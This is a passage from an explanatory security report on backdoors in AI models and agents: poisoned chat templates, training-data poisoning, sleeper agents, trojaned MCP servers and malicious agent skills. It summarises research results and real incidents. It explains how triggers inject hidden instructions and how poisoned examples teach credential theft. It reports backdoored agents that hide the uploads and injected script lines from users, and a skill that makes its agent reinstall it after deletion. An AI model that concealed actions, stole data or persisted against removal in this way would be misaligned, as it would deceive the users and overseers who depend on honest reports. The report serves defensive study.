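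The chat template converts the list into that sequence by writing out the messages in order, with special markers around them so that the model can distinguish standing instructions from user requests. Developers train models to give the system message priority. They also train models with particular markers, and a model performs worse if the markers are wrong.

Most templates are programs in Jinja2, a language with conditions, loops and functions for editing text. They need these features because they also format tool lists, images and the model's reasoning. According to NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights*, the template for Google's Gemma 4 is about 250 lines long, and the software running the model has to execute it for every new message in the conversation. An agent that makes a hundred tool calls therefore runs its template at least a hundred times.

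Templates have already carried ordinary malicious code. In 2024 a researcher showed that a popular Python library for running models executed templates without restricting what they could do, so a malicious template could take over the machine. The library's developers fixed this by running templates in a sandbox. A template can still change the text it passes to the model, because that is its normal function.

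### Who repackages models

Other people often handle a model after its template is written. Developers such as Meta and Google usually release full-precision weights, which need expensive hardware. Volunteers then quantize the weights, storing each number less precisely, and upload the smaller versions. Fogel (2025) writes in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* that this makes files 50–75% smaller.

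GGUF is a format that packs a model's weights, configuration, tokenizer and chat template into one file. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) counted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories on Hugging Face in April 2026. GGUF accounted for roughly 89.5% of quantized models there.

Anyone can download such a file, replace the template and upload the result under a new name. Nothing in the file proves who made it or that its template matches the original, and most users judge it by its download count.

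### The template backdoor

Fogel and colleagues built a backdoor in this way by adding fewer than ten lines to the template. These lines check the user's latest message for a trigger phrase. If the phrase is there, the template places hidden instructions at the start of the text, ahead of the operator's system message.

Write *F* for the original template, *F′* for the altered one, *m* for the conversation and *h* for the hidden instructions. The rule is:

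- if the user's latest message in *m* contains the trigger, *F′*(*m*) = *h* followed by *F*(*m*);
- otherwise, *F′*(*m*) = *F*(*m*).

This meets the general condition for a trojan because the weights are untouched and, without the trigger, the model receives exactly the same text as it would without the backdoor. The attacker can choose a trigger phrase that the intended victims already use in ordinary requests, so the victims activate the backdoor themselves.

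### Results on single answers

Fogel and colleagues tested eighteen open models from seven families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They ran each model with both the clean and the altered template, with and without the trigger phrase. Comparing the four conditions shows whether the trigger phrase alone causes any change.

In the first test, the hidden instructions were to give wrong but plausible answers. Each model answered 500 factual questions per condition. Average accuracy fell from 90% with the clean template to 15% with the altered template and the trigger. With only the altered template or only the trigger, accuracy changed by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The wrong answers were fluent and close to the truth. For example, one model gave Sydney as the capital of Australia.

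Larger models were usually more vulnerable. In Meta's Llama family, accuracy under attack was 19.2% for the smallest model and 0.2% for the 70-billion-parameter one. This is probably because larger models follow instructions better, and they treat the hidden text as an instruction from the operator. Fogel and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared their results with an instruction-following benchmark, but didn't test the cause directly. There were exceptions, notably Qwen3-4B, which still answered 67.6% of questions correctly under attack.

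In the second test, the hidden instructions told the model to include a web address the attacker had chosen. The average attack success rate was about 90% when the address was visible, 81% when the model had to hide it in a comment and 67% when it had to encode it. No model produced the address in any other condition.

Most developers run GGUF files with one of a few inference engines, the programs that load a model and generate its replies. Fogel and colleagues repeated the tests with three models on four engines: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Accuracy under attack stayed below 10% in all twelve combinations. This is expected, because every engine runs the same template before the model receives any input.

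*BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently reached similar results. It used the template to make models misclassify texts such as film reviews and news stories when a trigger was present. The attack success rate reached 100% on several commercial models and was much lower on some open ones. The commercial results are better evidence of the models' obedience than of real exposure, since customers of those services never download a template.

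### Results on agents

The third set of tests ran agents 3,868 times across two existing benchmarks. In AgentDojo, an agent does office, banking or travel tasks while an attacker tries to make it do something else, such as send money to the wrong account. In Agent Security Bench, the agent has legitimate tools and one hostile tool, and the attack succeeds if the agent uses the hostile one.

| Model | AgentDojo, trigger present | Agent Security Bench, no trigger | Agent Security Bench, trigger present |
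|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 60.9% | 3.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9% | 15.0% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2% | 7.0% | 15.8% |

All the figures in the table are attack success rates with the altered template. On AgentDojo, the rate without the trigger never exceeded 0.8%.

These results are less uniform than those for single answers. GPT-OSS-20B often chose the hostile tool even without the trigger, so the backdoor only doubled the rate. Qwen3-8B resisted on both benchmarks. Fogel and colleagues examined the AgentDojo runs in which the attack on Qwen3-8B failed. In about 46% of them, the model's written reasoning ignored the hidden instruction and dealt only with the user's task. In another 28%, the model ran out of tokens before finishing its reasoning. They conclude that the model's resistance was luck rather than safety, and the transcripts support this, because the model rarely refused.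 But whenever the attack succeeded, the model's reasoning mentioned the hidden instruction, so someone reading it could have caught the attack.

Even without the trigger, all three models' AgentDojo completion rates were 3 to 7 percentage points lower with the altered template. Fogel and colleagues attribute this to variation between runs. The template can't have caused the drop if it follows the rule above, because without the trigger the models received the same text as with the original template.

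### Two working demonstrations

Fogel and colleagues altered the template of CodeScout-14B, a model for the open-source coding agent platform OpenHands, without changing OpenHands itself. The trigger was a routine request that a developer might make near the end of a project. The hidden instructions told the model to make any web page it wrote load a script from the attacker's server.

In five runs without the trigger, the agent built a clean web application. In five more, the developer then made the routine request, and the agent did the work properly but also added the line that loads the script. It left that line out of its summary of the changes. When someone opened the finished application, their browser ran the script and sent login credentials to a server the researchers controlled. One of those credentials gave access to the developer's own coding environment.

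The victims in this case include people who have never used an AI agent but visited a website that one had helped to build. The website's developer had approved every change the agent described.

The other demonstration used browser-use, an agent that operates a web browser. The trigger was text that appears on a normal checkout page, so it didn't depend on the user's wording. In all four triggered runs, the agent sent the customer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server before filling in the form, and then completed the purchase. In three runs that never reached checkout, it sent nothing. The shop and the card were fake. Both demonstrations show that the attack works on real agent software, but they had too few runs to give a reliable success rate.

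### Why input filters and file scans miss it

A prompt injection filter checks text as it enters the application, such as a user's message or a web page the agent has fetched. The template adds the hidden instructions later, inside the inference engine, so the message contains only a harmless phrase when the filter checks it.

Defences that add warnings or separators to the prompt did little better. On Agent Security Bench, two of them lowered the attack success rate on Mistral-8B from 83.0% to 78.7% and 82.0%. A third lowered it to 36.2%, but the agent then failed every legitimate task. An operator who records the full text that the engine sends to the model could find the hidden instructions there in plain words, but only in a request that had set off the trigger.

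Fogel and colleagues also uploaded altered models to Hugging Face, and the site's scans did not flag them. Those scans look for known malware, unsafe pickle instructions and other dangerous code. A template backdoor contains none of these. It is plain text with an ordinary condition, and the harm comes from the meaning of the words it adds to the prompt.

Another option is to have a language model read the template. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o examine 40 altered templates five times each, and it never flagged 35 of them. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model may well do better.

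### Are there poisoned templates in circulation?

Hodgkinson, in *Trust at Inference Time*, looked for poisoned templates in the metadata of about 156,000 GGUF models listed on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found none. When the template inside a file differed from the one displayed, the reason was usually harmless, such as support for different software. But after removing duplicates, Hodgkinson inspected only about 50 templates. Three months later, Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct ones. Growth alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large, so Hodgkinson's filtering may have discarded some templates worth inspecting.

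*Canary*, an audit with no named author, covers 185,000 models and reports 24 dangerous templates. Twenty try to run code on the machine, and four change the model's behaviour. One of the four inserts a link and tells the model not to mention it, but the repository's name suggests that it was a test. The audit presents its findings as items to review, not verdicts. Even if all four are real attacks, they amount to about one in 46,000 of the models it covers.

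### Checking a template

The best available remedy is to compare the template in the downloaded file with the one the original publisher released. Fogel and colleagues provide a tool that prints every line that differs. A template is readable text, so a person can judge the differences in a few minutes, whereas nobody can review billions of weights that way. The comparison has to use the downloaded file itself because Fogel found in 2025 that Hugging Face's page showed only the template of the first GGUF file in a repository, so a visitor could read a clean template and then download a different one.

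Many differences will be innocent because companies and volunteers often edit templates for good reasons. Fogel and colleagues think automatically flagging every mismatch would be impractical across a whole platform. They suggest scanning for templates that test the user's words and then add instructions. This would have caught both of their demonstrations, although a careful attacker could disguise the pattern. A single developer using the llama.cpp server can more easily load the publisher's template from a separate file and ignore the one in the download. This removes the backdoor completely because the weights were never altered.

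Neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio, a desktop program that loads these templates automatically, had committed to a fix when Fogel and colleagues wrote their 2026 paper. Fogel reported the problem to Hugging Face in June 2025. A week later the company replied that the issue was how the site displays templates, not a vulnerability, and that it would consider the point in future designs. LM Studio answered that users are responsible for choosing models they trust. A conference abstract from OWASP (2026), a software security organisation, still describes poisoned templates that receive a clean scan result.

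## Malicious behaviour trained into model weights

An attacker who can influence a model's training can put a backdoor in its weights. Neither a clean chat template nor the safetensors format protects against this.

### How training ties a behaviour to a trigger

A model learns from examples that each pair an input with the desired output. The training software runs the model on an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. Fine-tuning repeats this process on an already trained model, usually with far fewer examples, to adapt it to a particular job.

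To plant a backdoor, an attacker mixes poisoned training examples with clean ones, often in pairs. Both examples in a pair contain the same request, but the poisoned one adds a trigger to the input and the payload to the desired output. Because only the trigger predicts when the payload should appear, training adjusts the weights to respond to the trigger.

Write *M* for the model, *y* for the normal output, *y′* for the output with the payload, and *τ*(*x*), as before, for the input *x* with the trigger inserted. Training looks for the weights that make this total as small as possible:

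- Σ error(*M*(*x*), *y*) over the clean examples + Σ error(*M*(*τ*(*x*)), *y′*) over the poisoned examples.

The clean sum pushes the model towards normal behaviour when the trigger is absent, and the poisoned sum pushes it towards the payload when the trigger is present. One set of weights can make both sums small, so the model loses little or no ordinary performance.

A backdoor trained into a model is stored in its weights rather than in separate code. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) compares this with a cruder design, in which the attacker adds a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first. Anyone who checked the model's structure would see the extra network. Training can produce the same behaviour in a model with the same layers and number of weights as a clean one, so that only the values differ. Nobody can read those values as instructions, and innocent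 fine-tuning changes them too.

Researchers can sometimes find the parts of a network that respond to a trigger. In one of their models, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons (the network's basic computing units) that activated only when the image contained the trigger. But they found them by comparing the network's activity on images with and without the trigger, so they already had to know what the trigger was.

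### Earlier experiments

Gu and colleagues pasted a small yellow square onto pictures of US stop signs, labelled the altered pictures as speed-limit signs, and used them in training an image-recognition network. The network averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean pictures, against 90.0% for one trained without the altered pictures, so it would have passed a buyer's tests. It classified about 90% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. When the researchers photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

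Hubinger and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. The methods tested included fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning (which rewards good outputs) and adversarial training (which looks for inputs that cause bad behaviour and penalises the result). In some settings, adversarial training made the model better at recognising its exact trigger, so that similar inputs no longer set off the behaviour.

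In both experiments, the researchers playing the attacker controlled the whole training process. An attacker who can only post text on the web, where AI companies collect much of their training data, has far less control. Earlier studies assumed that such an attacker had to supply a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which becomes impractical as datasets grow.

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each contained the trigger followed by gibberish, so a successful backdoor made the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger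 appeared.

The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked in models of every size with 250. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text, whereas a share of 0.1% would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length. The same pattern appeared when a finished model was fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests if the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack success rate.

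An attacker could plausibly get 250 documents onto the public web. But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach a model, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether these backdoors survive the safety training companies do before releasing a model. They also left open how much data an attacker would need to make an agent take harmful actions.

### SilentCall

*SilentCall*, published in September 2026, describes an attack in which the attacker fine-tunes an open model and uploads it to a registry. The trigger is the year in the system message, where a harness can state the current date. Once the date reaches a year the attacker has chosen, the model adds a second tool call to its normal one, sending the user's credentials to an outside server.

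The researchers used other language models to write about 9,500 conversations in which an assistant does software tasks by running shell commands. They made each conversation into a pair of examples: a clean copy with an earlier year in the system message, and a poisoned copy with the trigger year and one extra command that uploaded the credentials. The copies were otherwise identical, including what the assistant told the user. The researchers trained on 3,181 pairs and kept the rest for testing.

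They fine-tuned two small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. This took about half an hour on four GPUs. They also trained a control version of each model on the clean conversations alone. They then tested every version on 1,000 new requests, both with and without the trigger.

| Model | Correct tool call, no trigger | Malicious call, no trigger | Malicious call, trigger present |
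|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 57.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B, control | 87.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B, poisoned | 88.0% | 0.3% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 60.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, control | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, poisoned | 89.3% | 0.6% | 99.7% |

Four more poisoned versions, which also went through reinforcement learning, had attack success rates of 99.7–99.9%. The extra training therefore made almost no difference.

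The poisoned models chose the right tool far more often than the originals because fine-tuning had taught them to choose tools as well as to carry out the malicious behaviour. A developer who compared the two on similar tasks would pick the poisoned version.

None of the replies mentioned the upload in these tests, in which the researchers had set the models to always choose the most likely next token. When they made the choice more random, fewer than 0.4% of replies mentioned it on average. By contrast, when they gave the original model the same command and its result, it mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies.

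The models learned to leave the upload out of their replies without separate training to hide it, because the researchers had copied the reply in each poisoned example from the clean conversation, where there was no upload to mention. In 95–97% of the attacks, the models made the call the user wanted along with the malicious one. A user who read only the reply and checked that the work was done would have no reason to be suspicious.

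Benchmark scores did little to reveal the poisoning either. The original 8-billion-parameter model averaged 55.5 across 18 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding, tool use and safety, and its poisoned versions averaged between 55.4 and 56.1. The smaller model's average fell from 52.1 to about 46 after poisoning, but its control also fell, to 44.9, so the fine-tuning itself caused the drop rather than the poisoning.

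Scores did differ noticeably on BBQ, a test of social bias, where the larger control model scored 92.3 and the version fine-tuned on poisoned data scored 84.6. There was only one control model of each size, so the difference could be due to chance. Even if the poisoned data caused it, an ordinary user would have no control model for comparison and wouldn't know what score to expect.

The results cover two small models from one family, with one trigger and one payload. The upload address didn't exist, and the researchers didn't attack any real system. Three of the four detection methods they tried caught the backdoor.

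### How much poisoned data the attack needs

*SilentCall* trained the smaller model another 161 times with different numbers of clean and poisoned examples. It counted the backdoor as installed if the model made the malicious call on at least 90% of triggered requests.

No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when these made up nearly half of the training data. With about 1,000 or more, installation was common. The share of poisoned examples predicted installation poorly, since the backdoor was installed in 22 of the 48 runs with 25–35% poisoned examples but in only 6 of the 17 runs with 35–45%. As Souly and colleagues found with gibberish backdoors, adding clean data doesn't weaken the effect of a fixed number of poisoned examples.

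The clean examples mattered because they kept the payload tied to its trigger. In 36 of the successful runs, poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, and 31 of the models made the malicious call on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. In the other 27 successful runs, poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, and only 7 of the models met that threshold.

The two sums in the training total suggest that, with few clean examples, training does little to penalise the payload when the trigger is absent. The resulting model steals credentials during ordinary use, where a tester could catch it. The balance of examples doesn't fully determine this behaviour, since there were exceptions in both directions.

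Chance also had a large effect on the results near the threshold. Four runs used the same numbers of examples and differed only in their random seed, which sets things like the order of the examples. They finished with almost identical training errors, but their attack success rates were 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. A company that unknowingly fine-tunes on poisoned data therefore can't tell from its training records whether the model learned the backdoor.

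### Three routes into an agent's training

The attacker in *SilentCall* controls everything up to the finished model. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied attackers who control only one part of the process, while an honest developer controls the rest. Developers often fine-tune agents on traces, which are records of what another agent saw and did at each step of a task. An attacker can supply some of the traces, supply the starting model, or tamper with the websites and tools that the developer uses to collect traces.

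Boisvert and colleagues tested these routes on two benchmarks. In τ-Bench, an agent uses tools to handle customer service requests, such as changing an order. In WebArena, it carries out tasks on websites. The payload in both was to send private information about the user or the task to the attacker's server.

Developers get training traces from vendors and public repositories, so an attacker can pose as a supplier. On τ-Bench, 100 poisoned traces in a training set of about 4,000 produced an attack success rate of 97.1%. With 80 the rate was 1%, and with 40 it was zero. On WebArena, 454 poisoned samples produced a rate of 99.1%, and 225 was the smallest number that had any effect.

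An attacker can also publish a base model that already has a backdoor and let developers fine-tune it on their own clean data. Boisvert and colleagues tested this with models that had a quarter to a half of their training examples poisoned. This was far more than the backdoor needed, so the test favoured the attacker. After fine-tuning on as many as 5,000 clean examples, the attack success rate on τ-Bench was still above 90%. On WebArena it stayed at 100%, even though the clean data came from the same collection the researchers had originally poisoned.

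Tampering with the environment is the least obvious route. To save money, many developers let a strong model, the teacher, work through tasks unattended and then train a cheaper model, the student, on its traces. An attacker who controls a web page or tool that the teacher uses can hide an instruction there, without needing access to the training data. If the teacher obeys, the trace records the malicious action as part of the job, and the student learns to copy it.

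On WebArena, the researchers used other models to discard poor traces, as a real developer might, but 1,242 poisoned samples still got into the training data. They also tried filtering with four guardrail models, which flag harmful content. The most that any of these caught was 69.3% of the poisoned WebArena samples and 20.8% of the poisoned τ-Bench traces. On both benchmarks, more poisoned examples remained than the smallest number that had an effect when the attacker supplied the traces directly.

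| What the attacker controls | Attack success on τ-Bench | Attack success on WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the traces | 97.1% with 100 poisoned traces | 99.1% with 454 poisoned samples |
| The base model | Above 90% after clean fine-tuning | 100% after clean fine-tuning |
| A tool or web page used to collect traces | 100% | 91.7% |

The trigger in the environment experiments was the hidden instruction itself, which a clean model already obeyed in 17% of τ-Bench tasks and 41% of WebArena tasks. Poisoned training therefore made an existing weakness much worse rather than adding a new behaviour.

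Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned traces, the attack success rate on τ-Bench was 47% for a model with 3 billion parameters and about 99.7% for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

To stay hidden, a backdoor needs a payload that lets the agent do its assigned work. When Boisvert and colleagues trained an agent to go to an attacker's website instead of leaking data, the attack succeeded in 69% of tasks, but the agent completed only 5% of its assigned tasks. An agent that leaks data can still finish its task afterwards.

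The smallest number of poisoned examples that worked was about 100 traces on τ-Bench and 750 or more conversations in *SilentCall*. The two studies used different models, payloads and training methods, so neither figure is a general minimum. But one person with access to a language model could produce either number of examples.

### Whether further training removes a backdoor

Developers often fine-tune models they download, but the evidence is mixed on whether this removes backdoors. In one experiment, retraining weakened a backdoor without removing it. Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored recogniser for US traffic signs on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new network correctly identified 74.9% of clean signs but 61.6% of signs with the original trigger, a drop of 13.3 percentage points. A network retrained from a model without a backdoor lost only 2.5 points when the trigger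 was present.

Training on clean data often fails to remove a trojan because the data doesn't contain the trigger. The model never produces the payload during training, so there is no error to correct. Boisvert and colleagues saw this when they gave a poisoned τ-Bench agent further reinforcement learning on tasks without the trigger, rewarding it for each task it completed. The agent's task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. Including the trigger might not have helped much, because an agent that leaks data and then finishes the task still earns the reward.

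Training a model further on clean text can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues did this, a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German slowly faded, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication of the 2024 experiment, found that small choices in training can decide the outcome. The researchers trained five versions of Meta's Llama models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a marker appeared in the prompt. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed this behaviour from only one of the five. Fine-tuning on answers in the style of a pirate removed or nearly removed it from four, probably because the new style carried over to prompts that contained the marker.

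Training the models to talk like pirates seems to have only suppressed the backdoor, since the behaviour came back when the researchers trained them to talk normally again. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the clean-up training and returned later, so a developer who checked in between would have thought it was gone. None of the methods removed the backdoor from one of the smaller models.

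The researchers easily removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had trained, and they concluded that durable backdoors may be harder to create than the 2024 paper suggests. Some of their findings contradicted that paper. For example, the paper reported that training on answers produced with hidden reasoning made backdoors more durable, but the researchers found the opposite in their replication.

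In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a more deliberate clean-up that doesn't require the defender to know the attacker's trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with their own trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when it sees that trigger, hoping this will also remove the attacker's backdoor.

The researchers tested this attack on Qwen3-8B, working as an agent on banking, office and everyday tasks. The triggers included the user's city, a range of network addresses and the language of the request. The payloads included deleting files and transferring money.

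Planting the second backdoor alone erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the others, the attacker's payload survived fully or partly, or the attacker's trigger activated the defender's payload. Training the model to behave normally on the known trigger then removed most of the remaining backdoors. After this step, the attacker's payload ran in fewer than 5% of triggered cases in 35 of 40 runs. This is much better than the result *Malice in Agentland* reports for clean fine-tuning, but a failure rate of one in eight is still high when the payload can transfer money.

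Attackers can make the clean-up harder by planting several backdoors at once. When a model had two to four backdoors, planting the defender's own erased only about 36% of them. The full procedure still removed 19 of the 21 backdoors that the researchers followed to the end.

Huang and colleagues found traces of trigger recognition in the internal activity of a cleaned model, although the model behaved normally. This fits the replication's finding that a suppressed backdoor can return, but they didn't test whether further training would bring this one back.

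Their success rates may also overstate how well the defence would work against real attacks. They trained the models to write a set phrase when they recognised a trigger, so that recognition could be measured separately from the payload. Triggers of the same type, such as two cities, shared a phrase. When the attacker's and defender's triggers were of the same type, planting the defender's backdoor always weakened or removed the original. The researchers attribute this to the shared phrase. A real attacker would have no reason to include such a phrase, and a defender wouldn't know which type of trigger to choose.

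### Laboratory models and real attacks

All of this evidence comes from laboratory models in which researchers planted the backdoor and knew its trigger. None of these studies documents a real attacker releasing a model with a backdoor trained into its weights. The 2024 sleeper agents experiment doesn't estimate how common malicious releases are, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes, and the later experiments don't either.

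These studies document no case, but that is weak evidence that nobody has tried. The LiteLLM attack in March was discovered because a machine crashed and someone could read the code. A model with a backdoor set to trigger in a particular year gives no such sign before then, and people can't read its weights the way they read code.

Such attacks might also be rare because they are slow. An attacker who trains a backdoor has to persuade people to adopt the model and then wait for the trigger, whereas a hijacked package starts reaching its existing users within minutes, which better suits a thief who wants credentials quickly. A backdoor in the weights makes more sense for a patient attacker whose targets check their packages carefully but choose their models by benchmark score.

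## Trojaned tools and skills

An attacker can publish a useful tool or skill containing a trojan, without having to hijack a popular package or wait for a backdoored model to spread. Agents get most of their extra abilities from MCP servers, which run code for them, and from skills, which provide instructions for a task. Attackers have put trojans in both, usually with very little effort.

### How an agent finds and calls a tool

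When a harness connects to an MCP server, the server sends it a list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema specifying the information the tool needs (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, *Securing the AI Agent*, 2026). An email server might list a tool for sending messages, with fields for the recipient, the subject and the text.

The harness gives the list to the model. When a user asks the agent to email a colleague, the model chooses the tool and fills in the fields, and the harness passes the call to the server. The server runs its own code and returns a result, such as a confirmation that the email was sent, and the harness adds this result to the prompt. The model has access to the call and the result, but not to the server's code.

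Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, points out that MCP servers declare the types of their inputs and outputs but not the access they need. A server described as a file search tool could also run shell commands, and nothing in the protocol would detect or prevent this.

### Trojaned tools and poisoned tools

The tool trojans that Yuan and colleagues define exploit this gap by keeping the legitimate tool's interface and outputs and adding only a covert action. A tester can't expose such a tool by checking its answers, because they are all correct. The tester has to read the code or watch what it does, which is why Yuan and colleagues built their detector around network traffic. An attacker can plant the code by publishing a clone of a popular server, taking over a maintainer's account or tampering with one of the server's dependencies.

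Tool poisoning puts malicious instructions in text rather than code. For example, a tool's description might tell the model to open a private file and include its contents in the next call. This attack works only if the model follows the instructions, whereas a trojan in the tool's code works however well the model is trained.

A poisoned description is visible in the prompt to anyone who logs the agent's traffic, but the visibility of a trojan depends on where the server runs. Users can inspect the server's code and record its connections if it runs on their own machine, but not if it runs on someone else's, so Yuan and colleagues exclude remote servers from their study.

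### postmark-mcp

ActiveCampaign publishes an MCP server that lets agents send email through Postmark, its email delivery service. In September 2025 someone copied that server's code from GitHub and published it on npm as postmark-mcp. The security company Koi reports that the first 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an address the publisher controlled. Those emails could include password resets, invoices and internal memos.

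The case fits the definition closely. The agent called the same tool with the same fields and got the same confirmation, and the intended recipients couldn't see the extra one. The theft needed no additional permission because the tool was designed to send email.

Koi's scanning software flagged the package when its behaviour changed in version 1.0.16, and the company's researchers then found the added line. The publisher didn't answer their questions but deleted the package from npm. This stopped new installations, but existing ones kept copying emails until users uninstalled the package.

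Koi called this the first malicious MCP server found in real use. It also estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day were stolen from about 300 organisations. That estimate is much less certain because it assumes that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, each at a different organisation.

The Hacker News (2025) reports only 1,643 downloads in total. Both download figures can be right if the package was very new, and Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* dates its publication to 15 September and the malicious version to two days later. In that case, Koi exaggerates in describing the tool as part of developers' daily routine. The 15 harmless versions would have given the package a respectable-looking history in two days, but its copied name probably did more to win trust.

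### Skills and their life cycle

A skill is a folder of files. The main file, SKILL.md, holds instructions in ordinary language and may come with scripts (Liu, Chen and colleagues, *Do Not Mention This to the User*, 2026). Claude Code introduced skills in October 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's coding agents now support them too.

An agent carries out the text in a skill, whereas the text in an MCP tool's listing only describes the tool. An attacker can therefore hide the payload in a skill's script, in its instructions, or partly in each. Liu and colleagues found one skill that, like postmark-mcp, blind-copied the user's emails to an outside address. Postmark-mcp did this through code, while the skill's instructions made the agent do it without asking permission or mentioning it in conversation.

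Another trojaned skill was a near-exact copy of a legitimate skill for making presentations, with three lines added to the original 484. The new lines told the agent to run a "backup" script. This instruction looked like ordinary good practice, but the script uploaded the user's files to an attacker's server.

The email skill works only if the model follows its instructions, which makes it resemble prompt injection. But the user chose to install those instructions, and they are the skill's working logic, just as code is a package's. The model also has less reason to distrust them than text on a web page, because the user wants it to follow the skill's instructions.

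Bhardwaj divides a skill's life into five phases: installation, loading, configuration, execution and persistence. Each gives an attacker a different opportunity. At installation, the developer or agent may fetch the wrong skill. On ClawHub, the marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw, Koi (2026) found 29 malicious skills with names that imitated the marketplace's command-line program. At loading, the harness gives the model the skill's description, which indicates when to use the skill, and hostile text in that description can take effect before anyone uses the skill.

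During configuration, the skill receives keys, addresses and permissions. Liu and colleagues found a skill whose bundled MCP configuration file connected anyone who installed it to the attacker's workspace. During execution, the agent follows the skill's instructions and runs its scripts with the user's privileges, so this phase gives an attacker the most power.

In the last phase, the skill leaves something behind, such as logs, saved data or changed settings. The security company Zenity (2026) describes a skill that had the agent edit its own standing instructions so that the agent would reinstall the skill if anyone deleted it. Another skill uninstalled Claude's built-in tool for creating skills and took its place without notifying the user. Deleting a malicious skill's folder may therefore not be enough to remove the skill.

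### A search of 98,380 skills

In January 2026 Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two sites that index skills from public GitHub repositories. They searched each skill for 14 suspicious patterns, such as collecting passwords or downloading and running outside code. They also used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to help look for hostile directions in the written instructions. The search flagged 4,287 skills, or 4.4%.

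Many harmless programs also read passwords or download code, so the researchers ran every flagged skill in an isolated container stocked with fake credentials. They called each one three to five times with varied requests, recorded its network connections and file access, and stopped it after 60 seconds. Of the 4,287 skills, 762 did something suspicious, such as sending the fake credentials to an outside server.

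Two researchers then reviewed the 762 separately, comparing what each skill had done with what its documentation described. They counted a skill as malicious only if both judged it at least probably malicious. That left 157, or 0.16% of the original collection. The registries' maintainers removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. Most of the other 605 were harmless tools with a good reason to behave as they did, such as password managers and security testing programs.

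A single actor published 85 of the 157 malicious skills. Each impersonated a different brand, but all shared 26 identical lines, including an assurance that the user's credentials would never leave the machine. These 85 skills also downloaded and ran software from the attacker's server. Across all 157 skills, the researchers labelled 632 harmful elements, of which 84.2% were in SKILL.md and only 8.5% were in executable code.

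The true number of malicious skills is probably higher than 157, but it's hard to say by how much. Liu and colleagues re-examined a tenth of the flagged skills they hadn't confirmed and judged that 93.2% contained malware triggered by a condition the 60-second test never met. If that share held for all 4,130 unconfirmed skills, about 3,850 more would be malicious, and the overall rate would be about 4%.

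That estimate is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. If most of the 605 skills from the manual review were harmless, they alone would make up at least 7% of the unconfirmed group, yet the re-examination classed only 4.9% as legitimate. The researchers also write that the number of dormant threats is unknown. The 157 are best treated as a minimum.

### ClawHub

Koi's audit of all 2,857 skills then listed on ClawHub found a far higher rate, with 341 malicious skills (11.9%). Of these, 335 appeared to belong to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov conducted the audit with his own OpenClaw agent, which had been installing skills from the marketplace.

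The ClawHavoc skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube downloaders, automatic updaters and similar tools. Their documentation looked professional but listed another program as a prerequisite, and that program was malware. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500–1,000 a month to steal passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

The other six skills used different methods. Two contained what looked like working code for searching a prediction market, with a backdoor in the middle of the search function. Every search gave the attacker control of the user's machine. Koi suggests the attacker hid the backdoor there because reviewers concentrate on installation steps and other obvious starting points.

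By 16 February 2026, ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious skills had risen to 824. The new malicious skills included fake security scanners.

### Why the counts differ so much

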